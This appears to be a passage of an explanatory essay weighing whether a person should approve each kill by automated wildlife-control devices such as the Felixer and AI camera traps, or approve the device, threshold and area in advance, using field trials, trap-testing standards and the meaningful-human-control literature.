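# Approving each kill or approving the device: human authorization of automated lethal wildlife control

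## How automated killing devices work and where a person can approve the kill

Automated lethal wildlife control uses unattended devices to kill pest animals. A device detects an animal, classifies it by sensor or camera, and kills it if it appears to belong to a pest species. Conservation agencies and community groups in Australia and New Zealand use such devices against feral cats, rats, stoats and possums. Because nobody needs to be present when a device fires, the question arises of when in the process a person should decide. Under per-kill confirmation, a person must approve each kill before the device carries it out. Under policy-level authorization, a person approves the device, its firing threshold, its area and its period of use in advance, and the device then kills without further approval.

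### Why agencies kill predators

Automated killing devices are mostly aimed at introduced species that eat native ones. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) gives an estimate that cats kill 2.5 billion native animals in Australia each year. In New Zealand, *Clear traplines after successful predator control operation* (Department of Conservation, 2026) describes a predator control programme that rotates over about 1.8 million hectares, nearly a fifth of public conservation land. The programme is meant to protect birds such as the kea and the great spotted kiwi, which are most at risk as eggs, chicks and nesting adults. The older tools are poison bait, shooting, fences and ordinary traps, but other animals often eat the bait. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) cites work at a South Australian reserve where native animals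 took on average between 14% and 57% of the baits meant for cats. This makes a device that can distinguish a cat from a bilby (a small burrowing marsupial) attractive.

Both arrangements assume that the killing itself is permitted, which some people reject. A post on a cat website, *The inventor of the Felixer, a device which poisons feral cats*, calls the best-known Australian device "fiendish". For someone who holds that view, it hardly matters who approved the kill, or when. Reardon-Smith raises a narrower doubt, noting that the benefit to native species is ambiguous where a programme does not reduce cat numbers much. Neither objection favours one arrangement over the other.

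### The Felixer, step by step

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence and squirts poison gel at passing cats. The cat does not have to enter a trap or eat bait. Thylation, an Australian company, makes the device and leases it to land managers.

The process starts when something crosses the sensor beams. Older units used only rangefinders and classified an animal by which beams it broke and how fast. *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020) explains that a cat breaks the two middle beams but not the top and bottom ones, and does so at the speed of a walking cat. This rule works because, as Western Australia's conservation department, DBCA, points out, cats have a higher shoulder and belly line than many native animals of similar size, and a different gait.

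Thylation's device avoids firing on many native animals, but not all. Reardon-Smith reports that it fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs once managers used it outside the desert Thylation had designed it for. Thylation then added a camera with an image classifier, which works alongside the rangefinders on newer units.

An image classifier is a program, trained on many labelled pictures, that assigns a number to each possible category. For one frame, it might give 90 for possum, 9 for an empty scene and 1 for sheep. The score is the number for the category the device is meant to kill, and the threshold is the score above which the device treats the animal as a target. Anything else that might pass the device, including a person, is a non-target. When the score passes the threshold, the result is called a proposal, and the device either kills at once or, if the rules require it,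 requests approval. The older Felixers have no such score, but their operators can choose between a "conservative" and a "standard" set of rules, which serves the same purpose as setting a threshold.

If the animal counts as a target and is well placed, the device fires a poisonous gel onto its flank. PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020) gives the dose as 8 milligrams of 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), a poison that stops cells from getting energy out of food. The cat licks the gel off and dies some hours later. The Felixer resets itself after firing. It can hold 20 cartridges, but the Australian regulator normally allows only 10 at a time, which also limits how many animals a malfunctioning unit could poison before someone next visits it.

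The last step is logging. The Felixer takes a photograph every time something crosses its beam, whether or not it fires, and records the time, the place, and the animal's speed and angle. These records are important for oversight because a manager can look through the pictures to find the cats that the device let pass and the wallabies that it shot. But they are not necessarily available in real time. In the trial by Pedler and colleagues in the Strzelecki Desert of New South Wales, the data stayed on USB drives inside the units until staff uploaded them.

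### A trap with no classifier

The Goodnature A24, a New Zealand trap for rats and stoats, also kills repeatedly without a person, but it cannot distinguish one animal from another. A scented paste draws the animal into the trap. PCT's *Goodnature A24* explains that the animal brushes a leaf-shaped trigger, a piston powered by compressed gas strikes its skull, the body drops to the ground and the trap resets. According to Goodnature's *Why choose the A24?*, the trap can do this 24 times on one gas canister, the paste lasts up to six months, and an optional cap reports each kill to a phone over Bluetooth.

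Selection is entirely physical and depends on which animals like the bait, can fit their heads into the entrance, and live where somebody hung the trap. For *Non-target interactions and humane evaluation of a captive bolt trap*, a 2021 University of British Columbia thesis, Ryan put a camera on each of 17 baited but inactive A24s for nine weeks and recorded 2,282 interactions by 33 species. Most of the birds showed little interest, but raccoons and squirrels entered or reached into the trap 36 times when the entrance had no guard, and never when it had one. After Ryan activated the traps, they killed seven mice and one grey squirrel in 19 weeks, and struck a second grey squirrel without killing it.

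An A24 has no camera, so a person cannot confirm each kill unless someone adds a camera and an electronic lock. Reviewing kills afterward is also difficult. Gronwald and Russell (2021), in *Measuring rat relative abundance using camera traps and digital strike counters*, fitted ten A24s on a small New Zealand island with counters and used separate motion-activated cameras to monitor animals around the traps. A counter records that the piston moved, but identifying what was underneath requires a camera or a carcass that scavengers have not yet found. Anyone who installs an A24 therefore gives a kind of policy-level authorization in advance, with the entrance guard serving in place of a threshold.

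### What is in use in late 2026

New Zealand has two traps that combine a camera, a classifier and a killing mechanism. NZ Auto Traps makes one of them, the AT520-AI. According to the NZ Herald, a proximity sensor detects an approaching animal, the camera takes a series of images, the software classifies each in about a twentieth of a second, and the trap arms only on a positive identification. Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ's toughest terrain* gives the default threshold as 80% certainty. If the classifier recognizes a protected bird such as a kea or a weka, the trap locks for a set period.

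The other is the Multi-trap, from Critter Solutions. Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* reports that the user sets its threshold, usually at about 95%, and that an animal must pass it three separate times before the trap fires. The software also checks that the animal is in the right position for a quick death. This all runs on the trap itself, in fractions of a second and without a network connection.

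| Device | How it selects animals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Felixer | Rangefinders, with an AI camera on newer units | In use in Australia, on lease to trained operators |
| AT520-AI | AI camera | On the market and in use in New Zealand |
| Multi-trap | AI camera and other sensors | On the official list of available products; conservation projects still testing it |
| Spitfire (sprays poison on the animal's belly) | Sensors that recognize the species | In development |
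| High interaction rate trap | Thermal AI camera | Trap in development; camera available for monitoring |
| AT220 | Lure and trap design | Available; no image recognition |
| A24 | Bait, entrance and placement | Available; no image recognition |

The Multi-trap seems to be an early product, though its status is a little unclear. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* lists Critter Solutions' AI kill trap as available, whereas an earlier technology glossary from the department listed it as under development and only the AT520-AI as on the market. Would-be buyers still register their interest with the company, and Predator Free NZ describes the traps as being tested by selected projects. The Spitfire is at an earlier stage, and the department has dropped a version for stoats that used a different poison.

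Classifier-driven traps are also still few compared with simpler ones. RNZ (2025) reported in January 2025 that there were about 700 NZ Auto Traps devices in the country. To spare native birds, the firm had the traps switch off during the day, but this does not protect the kākā and kea that come out at night. The camera was meant to protect those birds.

### The points at which a person can decide

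A person can intervene at six points in the life of such a device, and most of them come long before any animal arrives.

The first stage is design, when the maker chooses the sensors, the training pictures and the list of species, and sets how much damage an error can do. The design can change after approval. Thylation changed the Felixer's firmware 11 times during the 30-month Strzelecki trial, so the device at the end differed slightly from the one the authorities had approved at the start.

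The user or a public body then sets the threshold, or the maker does so through a default. In the Strzelecki trial, the state parks service set it and insisted on the conservative setting for the first 24 months.

The site affects a device's accuracy as much as the software does. *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guidance document, recommends flat ground and a passage less than four metres wide, where a cat will walk past at right angles to the sensors. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in a Queensland rainforest scrape the ground with a shovel until it was level enough. In the Strzelecki trial, the one bilby that a Felixer fired on was walking over ground that staff had disturbed when they dragged the track in front of the unit to look for paw prints.

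Before they are armed to kill, Felixers and Multi-traps can run in a recording-only mode that logs what they would have killed. The Australian guidance requires at least two weeks in this mode before a trained and authorized person loads any poison. Pet owners also have some control, since a Bluetooth tag on a pet's collar deactivates the Felixer.

The fifth point at which a person could give approval is the single kill. No camera-equipped device now in use waits for a person's approval at this stage. A cat walking past a Felixer is soon out of range, and a Multi-trap may have no connection to send a picture. To add a reviewer (a person who approves or refuses proposals) here, the maker would have to add a reliable link and then either get an answer while the animal was still in range or hold the animal until the answer came. Older equipment, such as a cage or leghold trap, holds the animal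 alive, so whoever comes to the trap can see what it is before killing it or letting it go.

The last stage is review after the device has triggered, using photographs, counters or carcasses. Even simple traps now allow some review. The Department of Conservation's *New service makes remote trap monitoring more affordable* (2026) describes low-cost sensors that alert volunteers once a trap has sprung. This review comes too late to save the animal, but it can lead someone to raise the threshold, move the device or switch it off.

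In these terms, policy-level authorization means that people decide on the design, the threshold, the site and the arming, and perhaps look at the log later. Per-kill confirmation adds a decision at the fifth point. Someone still has to make the earlier decisions, including setting the threshold, which determines which animals the device refers to the reviewer. The reviewer can stop the device from killing a kea but can't act on a stoat that scored too low to be referred.

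### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

An automated killing device can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it treats a non-target animal as a target. This harms an animal that the programme may exist to protect, and if the animal dies, it is a wrong kill. A false negative occurs when the device lets a target pass. This also harms the animals the programme may exist to protect, though less visibly, because the surviving predator keeps eating them.

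For a given classifier, if an operator raises the threshold, the device spares more non-target animals but misses more cats. Cats that are small, wet or half hidden score lower than cats in full view, and some wallabies score higher than most wallabies, so the two groups' scores overlap. Any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some animals. ChannelLife New Zealand reports that one maker's traps in Australia kill feral cats but must spare possums, which are protected there, and that a black possum and a black cat can look much alike.

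Pedler and colleagues found that older Felixer units on the conservative setting fired at 20% to 23% of the cats that passed and 0.41% of the kangaroos. On the looser standard setting, they fired at 40% to 43% of cats and 2.25% of kangaroos. The standard setting therefore roughly doubled the firing rate for cats and raised the false positive rate for kangaroos more than fivefold, although the kangaroo figures rest on only four and five firings. A DBCA study in the jarrah forest of Western Australia found a proportionally larger increase in false positives: 0.02% of detections were wrongly classed as targets on the conservative setting and 0.7% on the standard one.

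A false positive does not always kill the animal. The kangaroos and wallabies in these studies tolerate 1080 well and do not groom themselves as cats do, so the gel was unlikely to hurt them. A piston would have been more likely to harm them. Some cats escape even when the Felixer identifies them correctly, because it also does not fire when a cat is moving too fast, or at too sharp an angle, for the gel to land properly.

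A better classifier can reduce both missed targets and firings at non-targets at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. The Felixers with AI cameras fired at 43.9% of cats, slightly more than the older units did on their looser setting, and at no non-targets. These results are encouraging, but the AI units ran for only 601 trap-nights, compared with more than 4,700 for the older models.

Repeated readings, as in the Multi-trap, also reduce false positives. If a weka had a 1 in 20 chance of passing the threshold on any one reading, and the readings were independent, it would pass three in a row only once in 8,000 times. The real gain must be smaller because the readings are not independent: three pictures of the same bird in the same bad light and odd posture will tend to produce the same mistake.

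A threshold of 95% on one of these devices is a cut-off on the classifier's own scale. It is not the percentage of stoats that the trap kills, or the percentage of its kills that are stoats. Two makers' scales may differ, so a trap set at 95% is not necessarily more careful than one set at 80%. An authorizing body needs to know the share of targets and the share of non-targets on which the device fires, and those figures have to come from a count in the field.

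### An invented network

A hypothetical network of 5,000 camera-equipped devices receives 10,000 animal visits a night, 1,000 by targets and 9,000 by non-targets. At the chosen threshold, the devices fire on 95% of targets and 0.5% of non-targets, and every firing kills. No such network exists, but its size is plausible. The Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026) reports 7,500 traps, of all kinds, in a single community project on one New Zealand peninsula. The 0.5% matches the limit in the Australian guidance, which forbids operators from loading a Felixer with poison if it misidentifies more than that share of non-targets in recording-only mode. The 95% is high compared with the Felixer trials.

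| Visits per night (invented) | Score passes the threshold | Score does not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Non-targets | 45 | 8,955 | 9,000 |
| Total | 995 | 9,005 | 10,000 |

Under policy-level authorization, the network kills 950 targets and 45 non-targets a night, and 50 targets escape. Under per-kill confirmation, reviewers receive the same 995 cases as proposals, about one in 22 of which is wrong. Each device makes a proposal only about every fifth night, so a volunteer with a few traps would seldom have one to review, but an office responsible for all 5,000 devices would have to review all 995 each night.

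Suppose the operators now choose a stricter threshold, at which the devices fire on 80% of targets and 0.1% of non-targets. Wrong kills fall from 45 a night to 9, and the number of targets that escape rises from 50 to 200. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many native animals the 150 extra surviving targets will kill and on whether the 36 animals spared each night are common blackbirds or kea, neither of which the classifier's error rates measure.

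The share of wrong proposals also rises as the programme succeeds. If trapping cuts visits by targets from 1,000 a night to 100, while other animals still make 9,000 visits and the devices keep their original threshold, the devices make 95 right proposals and the same 45 wrong ones. Nearly a third of proposals are then mistakes, up from less than a twentieth.

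## The case for a person approving every kill

In the hypothetical network of 5,000 devices, a reviewer who recognized every animal correctly would prevent all 45 wrong kills a night, and the devices would still kill 950 targets. No threshold achieves this, because a threshold only sorts scores the classifier has already given, while a person makes a new judgment from the picture.

Real reviewers approve some wrong kills and refuse some right ones. Suppose they refuse two-thirds of the wrong proposals and 2% of the right ones. Wrong kills then fall from 45 a night to 15, and 19 more targets survive. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, review is an improvement if a wrong kill is more than 0.63 times as bad as a missed target (19 divided by 30). In general, if reviewers refuse a share c of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones, a wrong kill has to be more than (950 × f) / (45 ×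 c) times as bad as a missed target. If reviewers refused 10% of the right proposals, 95 targets would survive and the ratio would rise above 3. A programme might accept that many missed targets to protect kea, but is unlikely to accept them to protect common blackbirds.

### Who defends the rule

Few authors, if any, defend per-kill confirmation for animals. Most of the people who want a human decision before each killing write about weapons.

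Work on the ethics of environmental robots and AI has touched on automated killing but has not addressed whether a person should approve each kill. In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) discuss the COTSbot, an underwater robot that finds crown-of-thorns starfish by image recognition and injects them with a toxin. They worry that some environmental robots could become autonomous enough to need no humans in the loop, but they mean computers that regulate whole ecosystems, and they take no ethical position. A follow-up, Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden's *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics* (2020), lists questions for the field. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) mention traps that recognize feral animals and spray them with poison. They count the suffering and death of both targeted and misidentified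 animals as harms, but say they propose no specific ethical or legal response.

In *LADYBIRD*, Oliver Bendel (2017), who works on the ethics of machines that meet animals, describes his design for a robot vacuum cleaner that stops in front of a ladybird and, if necessary, informs the user. This is a little like a request for approval, but the robot follows a decision tree that its developers write in advance (whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal, how big it is), and customers choose a version when they buy it. Some may want one that spares ladybirds and sucks up spiders. The design is therefore much closer to policy-level authorization. According to Robophilosophy, a website that covers his work, Bendel believes that autonomous machines should have rules that stop them from frightening, injuring or killing animals. Taken literally, such a rule would forbid a kill trap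 even if a person reviewed each kill.

The case for animals therefore has to borrow from the debate on weapons and from these authors' more general worries.

### Death is irreversible

Nobody can reverse a wrongly approved kill, whereas a stoat that a reviewer wrongly spares may walk past another trap the next day. An audit only helps the animals that come later. This limit matters most for rare species. A device that meets a protected bird once a year would need to kill several before an audit showed a pattern, and a small population may not be able to withstand those losses.

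Philosophers disagree about how much a mistaken kill harms the animal. As Coghlan and Parker explain, some deny that death harms animals, perhaps because animals have no desires about the future that death could frustrate. Others think death can be a very severe harm because it takes away the good things an animal would have had. A conservation agency can want to keep a kea alive without settling this question, but it might have to settle it to decide how much a blackbird matters.

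Refusing or delaying a kill can also do permanent harm, because a spared stoat may go on to eat a chick. Irreversibility therefore favours caution less clearly than it first seems to, and these losses have to be counted when weighing wrong kills against missed targets. The argument from irreversibility is also weaker against the Felixer's gel, which kangaroos tolerate, than against a piston.

### What the classifier has no category for

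A classifier trained to recognize cats will give a pet the same high score as a feral cat, so no threshold can separate the two. A person approving each kill might see the pet's collar. They might also notice that a female is producing milk and send someone to look for the den, because her young will starve if the trap kills her.

Makers can deal with cases like these once they have thought of them. Thylation's Bluetooth tag already protects pets whose owners fit one, and a developer could train a classifier to recognize collars. With a human reviewer, nobody has to list the cases beforehand. Coghlan and Parker give the example of kangaroos, whose hopping confused Volvo's self-driving software, which engineers had trained in the northern hemisphere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies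 by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, whereas a person who knew dogs would probably have ignored the snow.

This advantage depends on the picture showing the relevant detail, and a night-time infrared image of a wet cat may not show a collar. Coghlan and Parker say that farmers can read signs of suffering and illness that AI could miss, but a farmer stands next to the animal, while the reviewer sees only an image. The reviewer also needs permission to reject a kill when the device has identified the animal correctly, because a reviewer who is asked only whether the animal is a cat would have to say yes even if it had a collar.

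### A judgment about this animal

A manager who authorizes a device in March makes a judgment about cats in general, but in June the device kills a particular cat that nobody has considered. Some writers on weapons think such a general judgment is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, both critics of autonomous weapons, require a human operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Others, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in itself to let a machine control the life and death of a human being, however well the machine performs.

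The Holy See's objection is about human life, so extending it to stoats would require a further argument. That argument could start from Coghlan and Parker's view that harm is done to individual animals, which is different from harm to a species. If each animal matters, perhaps a person should decide on each killing.

However, this reasoning applies equally to poison bait, snap traps and the A24, none of which involves a decision about the individual animal. A defender could condemn all of them, or could argue that a camera and a data link create a duty to look, because not looking is then a choice. But a maker could avoid that duty by leaving out the camera, and the resulting trap would probably kill more non-target animals.

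It is also unclear what the reviewer would be deciding. In most pest programmes, the decision to kill feral cats has already been made as a matter of policy. The reviewer would therefore only confirm the species, unless they were also allowed to consider other factors, such as whether the animal has a collar or unweaned young.

### Keeping the number in view

Per-kill confirmation requires somebody to approve each death separately, whereas the person responsible under policy-level authorization may see only a monthly total. Coghlan and Parker suggest that some uses of technology tend to suppress compassion and distance people from animals, and that large automated farms may further turn animals into quantified objects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the concern that people who depend on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. Neither work tests these ideas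 on pest control.

Approval has this effect only if the person who orders the kills also approves them. If a volunteer or contractor does the reviewing, the official in charge sees no more than before. Repetition may also make the deaths seem routine, and the reviewer may then stop looking properly. A nightly count with photographs, sent to the official, would keep the official aware of the number of deaths without requiring anyone to approve each one. This is therefore mainly an argument for reporting rather than for approval.

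### Meaningful human control

The best-developed account of people's obligations when they hand decisions over to machines also comes from the weapons debate. Campaigners in that debate demand "meaningful human control", meaning that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to make this demand precise. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control their actions if the process behind their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory to decisions that pass through a machine and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

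Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons. It has to get the facts right across a wide range of situations, including ones that have not come up. A cat trap, for example, would have to treat an animal as a cat if it were one, but not if it were a wallaby. The wolf classifier failed this requirement even though it sorted its photographs correctly. The system must also change what it does when people's reasons change. If an agency stopped wanting to kill cats near a town, the devices there would have to stop killing them.

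Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The condition fails when the knowledge and the responsibility belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if a trap's developer knew that the classifier confused black possums with black cats, but the ranger who signed the authorization did not.

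The account deals with threats to people and extends to self-driving cars, but it does not cover pest control. It can be applied there fairly easily, because wanting to spare bilbies is a human moral reason like any other.

### Do tracking and tracing require a decision per kill?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not require a person to act close to the event in time or space. They illustrate tracing an outcome back to an earlier decision with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because he chose to drink. They also think that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. Running a trap in recording-only mode is one such check.

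Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not accept every form of advance approval. Roorda, writing about NATO, had argued that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons if they follow the existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without making them able to. A commander would have to know, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate within the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether anyone could switch it off at once. A trap manager would need to know less, but would still need to know the device's error rates at the site and which protected species live there.

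Approval at the moment of killing can also fail to give a person control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present and causes the death, but does not control it in the relevant sense.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A manager sets the policy after seeing error counts from the site, and answers for the result | Met for the reasons the device can represent | Met |
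| A manager signs on the maker's assurance | Depends on luck | Doubtful |
| A reviewer has a clear picture, enough time and authority to refuse | Met, possibly including collars and young | Met if the reviewer also understands what the device misses |
| A reviewer approves by reflex | No better than the device alone | The reviewer does not meet it |

A reviewer who approves by reflex may even make things worse. A manager who expects the reviewer to catch mistakes may accept a looser threshold for the device, while the reviewer assumes that the device is usually right. Each relies on the other, as the programmers and commanders do.

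So neither condition generally requires a person to approve each kill, though they may in particular places. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that current autonomous weapons, if left to choose targets unsupervised in an unstructured environment, would fail the tracking condition because they cannot make the distinctions that the law requires. A trap that cannot make the necessary distinctions fails in the same way, but an attentive reviewer might be able to make them. On a farm next to a village, where any cat may be somebody's pet, having a person review each kill could be the only way to satisfy the condition.

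The alternative is to keep the hard cases away from the device. The paper suggests separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. For traps, a fence or an entrance guard can serve the same purpose, and on a remote reserve there may be no pets to protect. On this account, a person must approve each kill where the device cannot represent a reason that matters and nobody can keep the animals concerned away from it.

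A killing can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and so is fully to blame. A manager who knows that a trap will kill wallabies and sets it anyway is in the same position.

### Pig traps that a person closes

Landowners in the United States and forestry staff in Germany already use traps that work only when a person gives the signal. Feral pigs live in family groups called sounders. In an ordinary corral trap, a pig closes the gate by touching a trip wire, often before the rest of the group is inside, and the pigs left outside learn to avoid traps. The University of Florida's extension service, UF/IFAS, says there is strong evidence that removing the whole sounder is the most effective way to reduce pig numbers and damage. A person watching by camera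 can wait to close the gate until the whole sounder is inside.

*Effectiveness and Efficiency of Corral Traps, Drop Nets and Suspended Traps* (Gaskamp, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes a test, on ranches in southern Oklahoma, of a trap that a person triggers remotely. The researchers hoisted a steel cage, 4.9 metres square, about a metre off the ground and put corn under it. When a webcam picked up movement, a laptop at the trap sent an alert to the trapper's phone. The trapper turned on infrared lights, watched the live video and sent a signal to drop the cage. Staff then shot the captured pigs in the head.

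| Trap | What triggers it | Estimated share of pigs removed | Person-hours per pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corral trap | A pig touches a trip wire | 48.5% | 2.3 |
| Drop net | A person at the site | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| Suspended cage | A person watching remotely | 88.1% | 0.64 |

To estimate the shares, Gaskamp and colleagues used cameras to identify pigs with distinctive coats or scars before trapping, then counted how many of them they caught. The suspended cage looks best, but the team had developed it and tested it in 2012, after the other traps had been tested in 2010 and 2011. They also did not record how long trappers spent watching the video, though they describe that time as minimal. The comparison between drop nets and corral traps is a little fairer because both were used in the same years. It also favours the trap that a person triggers, the drop net, though nets and pens differ in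 other ways that may affect the catch.

*Wild Pig Management and the Science Behind Trapping*, from the University of Georgia's Savannah River Ecology Laboratory, gives a reason to doubt this case. The laboratory found that drop traps made captures soonest, but corral traps and passive net traps also caught nearly all the targeted pigs in two to three weeks on average. It judged the differences between the traps insignificant. Trappers can apparently catch most of the pigs without anyone choosing the moment of capture.

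These trials measured how well the traps removed pigs, not how many other animals a human trigger saves. The Extension Foundation's *Traps & Trapping* lists avoiding deer and other non-target species among the advantages of camera-and-phone traps, but gives no count of the deer spared. It also warns that the traps are expensive and don't work well where mobile coverage is poor.

The trapper approves a capture, and the killing comes later. One signal covers a whole group of pigs, which for the suspended cage averaged 8.2 and once reached 30. A person with a rifle must then kill the animals at the trap, and can still let a deer go. In that respect, the arrangement is safer than approving a kill from a photograph. The trapper's task is also different, because the webcam's alert indicates only that something has moved, and the trapper has to identify the animals without a classifier's suggestion.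 Success at this task therefore does not show that people are good at checking a machine's proposals.

Holding animals alive until someone arrives is stressful for them. Westhoff, Fetzer and colleagues (2022), in *Stress Assessment of Wild Boar (Sus scrofa) in Corral-Style Traps*, studied 138 wild boar from 27 captures in Germany, in which a person watching live video closed the gate remotely. Hunters shot the boar an average of 1 hour and 32 minutes later. The median level of cortisol, a stress hormone, was 303 nanomoles per litre in the trapped boar, compared with 272 in boar from hunts with dogs and beaters and 62 in boar that a lone hunter shot from a hide. Boar caught alone had a median of 466, and those in groups of five or more had 272. Westhoff and colleagues caution that cortisol alone cannot establish how much the animals suffer. Still, to give a reviewer time to answer, a device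 would have to hold a cat or a stoat in much the same way, and usually alone.

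## The case for approving the device, its threshold and its area in advance

A device that kills immediately doesn't make the animal wait for a reviewer, but someone must decide beforehand what it may kill and where. Authorities in Australia and New Zealand already approve poisons and traps this way. They seldom argue that this is better than confirming each kill, but most of the case for advance approval comes from their rules and field trials.

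### Decisions made before any animal arrives

In the hypothetical network, the stricter threshold, which was set once, resulted in 9 non-target animals being killed a night, compared with 15 when reviewers worked every night and caught two-thirds of the mistakes. The stricter threshold also let more targets escape.

The choice of poison and region can matter even more. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023) report in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* that Felixers in the jarrah forest of Western Australia misidentified 18 woylies, small threatened marsupials that cats eat. They also judged that a single dose of the gel would not endanger an adult of any species involved. The woylies were therefore safe even though the classifier had misidentified them as cats and nobody had noticed in time.

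People can take months to decide on a device, its threshold and its area, while a reviewer with a cat in front of the camera may have only a few seconds. Before arming the devices, the jarrah forest team tested them on numbats (small striped marsupials) in pens, compared the dose with what local species can tolerate, and ran the devices in recording-only mode. The team also needed approval from an ethics committee, the national pesticide regulator, the health department and the conservation department's own risk assessors.

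An agency approving a programme can also ask whether the killing achieves anything, which it cannot judge from a photograph of one cat. In the jarrah forest, the Felixers fired at between 4 and 17 cats in each of four trials, but cat detections fell significantly in only one trial when compared with a similar area without Felixers. Wayne and colleagues think new cats may have moved in quickly. DBCA's *Process for Eradicat® approvals* requires anyone who wants to lay Eradicat, a poison sausage, in Western Australia to show that cats threaten the native animals at the site and that baiting is likely to be the best tool or an integral part of the programme, and to explain how they will measure the result.

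A fixed threshold also treats any two animals with the same score alike, whoever is on duty. This fairness is limited, because a black possum and a black cat may have the same score. But a manager who discovers the confusion knows that the device will probably repeat it, and can try to correct it. Thylation revised the Felixer's software during the Strzelecki Desert trial partly in response to data from sites across Australia, so a mistake at one site could lead to a correction at all of them. When a reviewer rejects a proposed kill, only one animal benefits unless somebody also reports the case to the maker.

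### How trap tests work

Trap testers approve a method of killing by trying it on a sample of animals. Nobody then checks that each later animal dies as quickly. In New Zealand, the government's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee publishes the test, and the current version is NAWAC (2019).

For a kill trap, testers let at least ten healthy animals approach it freely, in an enclosure or in the field, while observers stay out of sight. If the trap strikes an animal anywhere other than the head, neck or chest, the testers kill the animal immediately. Otherwise they check its corneal reflex, the blink that follows a puff of air on the eye, and record how long the reflex takes to disappear. They kill any animal that is still conscious after five minutes.

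To pass, a trap must meet both time limits for either class A (30 seconds and three minutes) or class B (three minutes and five minutes).

| Animals tested | Animals that may exceed the shorter limit | Animals that may exceed the longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |

NAWAC chose these numbers so that a pass gives 90% confidence that the trap meets the shorter limit for at least 70% of animals and the longer limit for at least 80%. A good trap is more likely to fail if the test uses few animals. On the shorter limit alone, a trap that meets it for 95% of animals has a 60% chance of passing with ten animals and a 98% chance with 20. The person submitting the trap must choose the sample size before the test starts, so they cannot keep adding animals until the trap passes.

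The Agreement on International Humane Trapping Standards (AIHTS), which the European Union, Canada and Russia negotiated in the 1990s, mainly covers species that people trap for fur. Its rule for kill traps requires at least 80% of a sample of at least 12 animals to become unconscious within a time limit and stay unconscious until they die. The limit is 45 seconds for the stoat, 120 seconds for martens and sables, and 300 seconds for the other listed species. The rule makes no allowance for chance, so a trap that really succeeds with only 70% of animals has about a one in four chance of passing with a sample of 12, compared with less than 3% under the New Zealand test with ten animals. The Fur Institute of Canada's *Canadian AIHTS Trap Certification Program* (2024) also provides for mechanical tests and a computer simulation.

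These tests are a good precedent for approving a device based on a sample, but the New Zealand test covers only how the animal dies. It excludes poison devices such as the Felixer and does not measure which animals a trap kills. The Department of Conservation's *Animal welfare and trapping*, which lists NZ Auto Traps' AT220 among the traps tested, makes the same reservation. In an appendix, NAWAC advises that a new trap should be at least as selective as the one commonly used, and that places with kiwi or weka may need special trials. Not every trap on sale has passed the test. In the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Guideline for assessing welfare performance of traps updated*, Gwyneth Verkerk, the committee's chair, warns that cheap supermarket traps are not guaranteed to be effective and humane.

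A trap that held an animal until a reviewer decided whether to kill it would come under a separate test for restraining traps, in which a veterinary pathologist examines at least 25 captured animals. For class A, at most eight of the 25 may have injuries worse than mild, and at most two may have injuries worse than moderate. The test does not cover distress, which is the main worry about holding a cat or a stoat for review.

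### Approving poison by class

Governments approve poisons for use on a kind of animal in a kind of place. According to *Baiting for feral cats*, from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA), landholders may lay at most 50 Eradicat baits per square kilometre, once a year in any given area. PIRSA's directions for the bait restrict it to cats, set the dose at 4.5 milligrams of 1080, and forbid its use within a kilometre of a home. A landholder who follows these rules can kill cats without seeking approval for each one.

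Other approvals have a named holder and fixed dates. A permit from the APVMA, Australia's national pesticide regulator, allows Biosecurity Queensland to use 1080 baits from 15 October 2021 to 31 August 2029, at no more than 40 baits per 100 hectares. The permit limits baits rather than deaths, and nobody has to state how many animals will die or what share of them will be non-target species.

The law already accepts poison baits, which leave no record of what ate them. Advance approval of a camera-equipped device such as the Felixer could be stricter, because the operator can count the device's mistakes from photographs before loading any poison.

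### The rules for the Felixer

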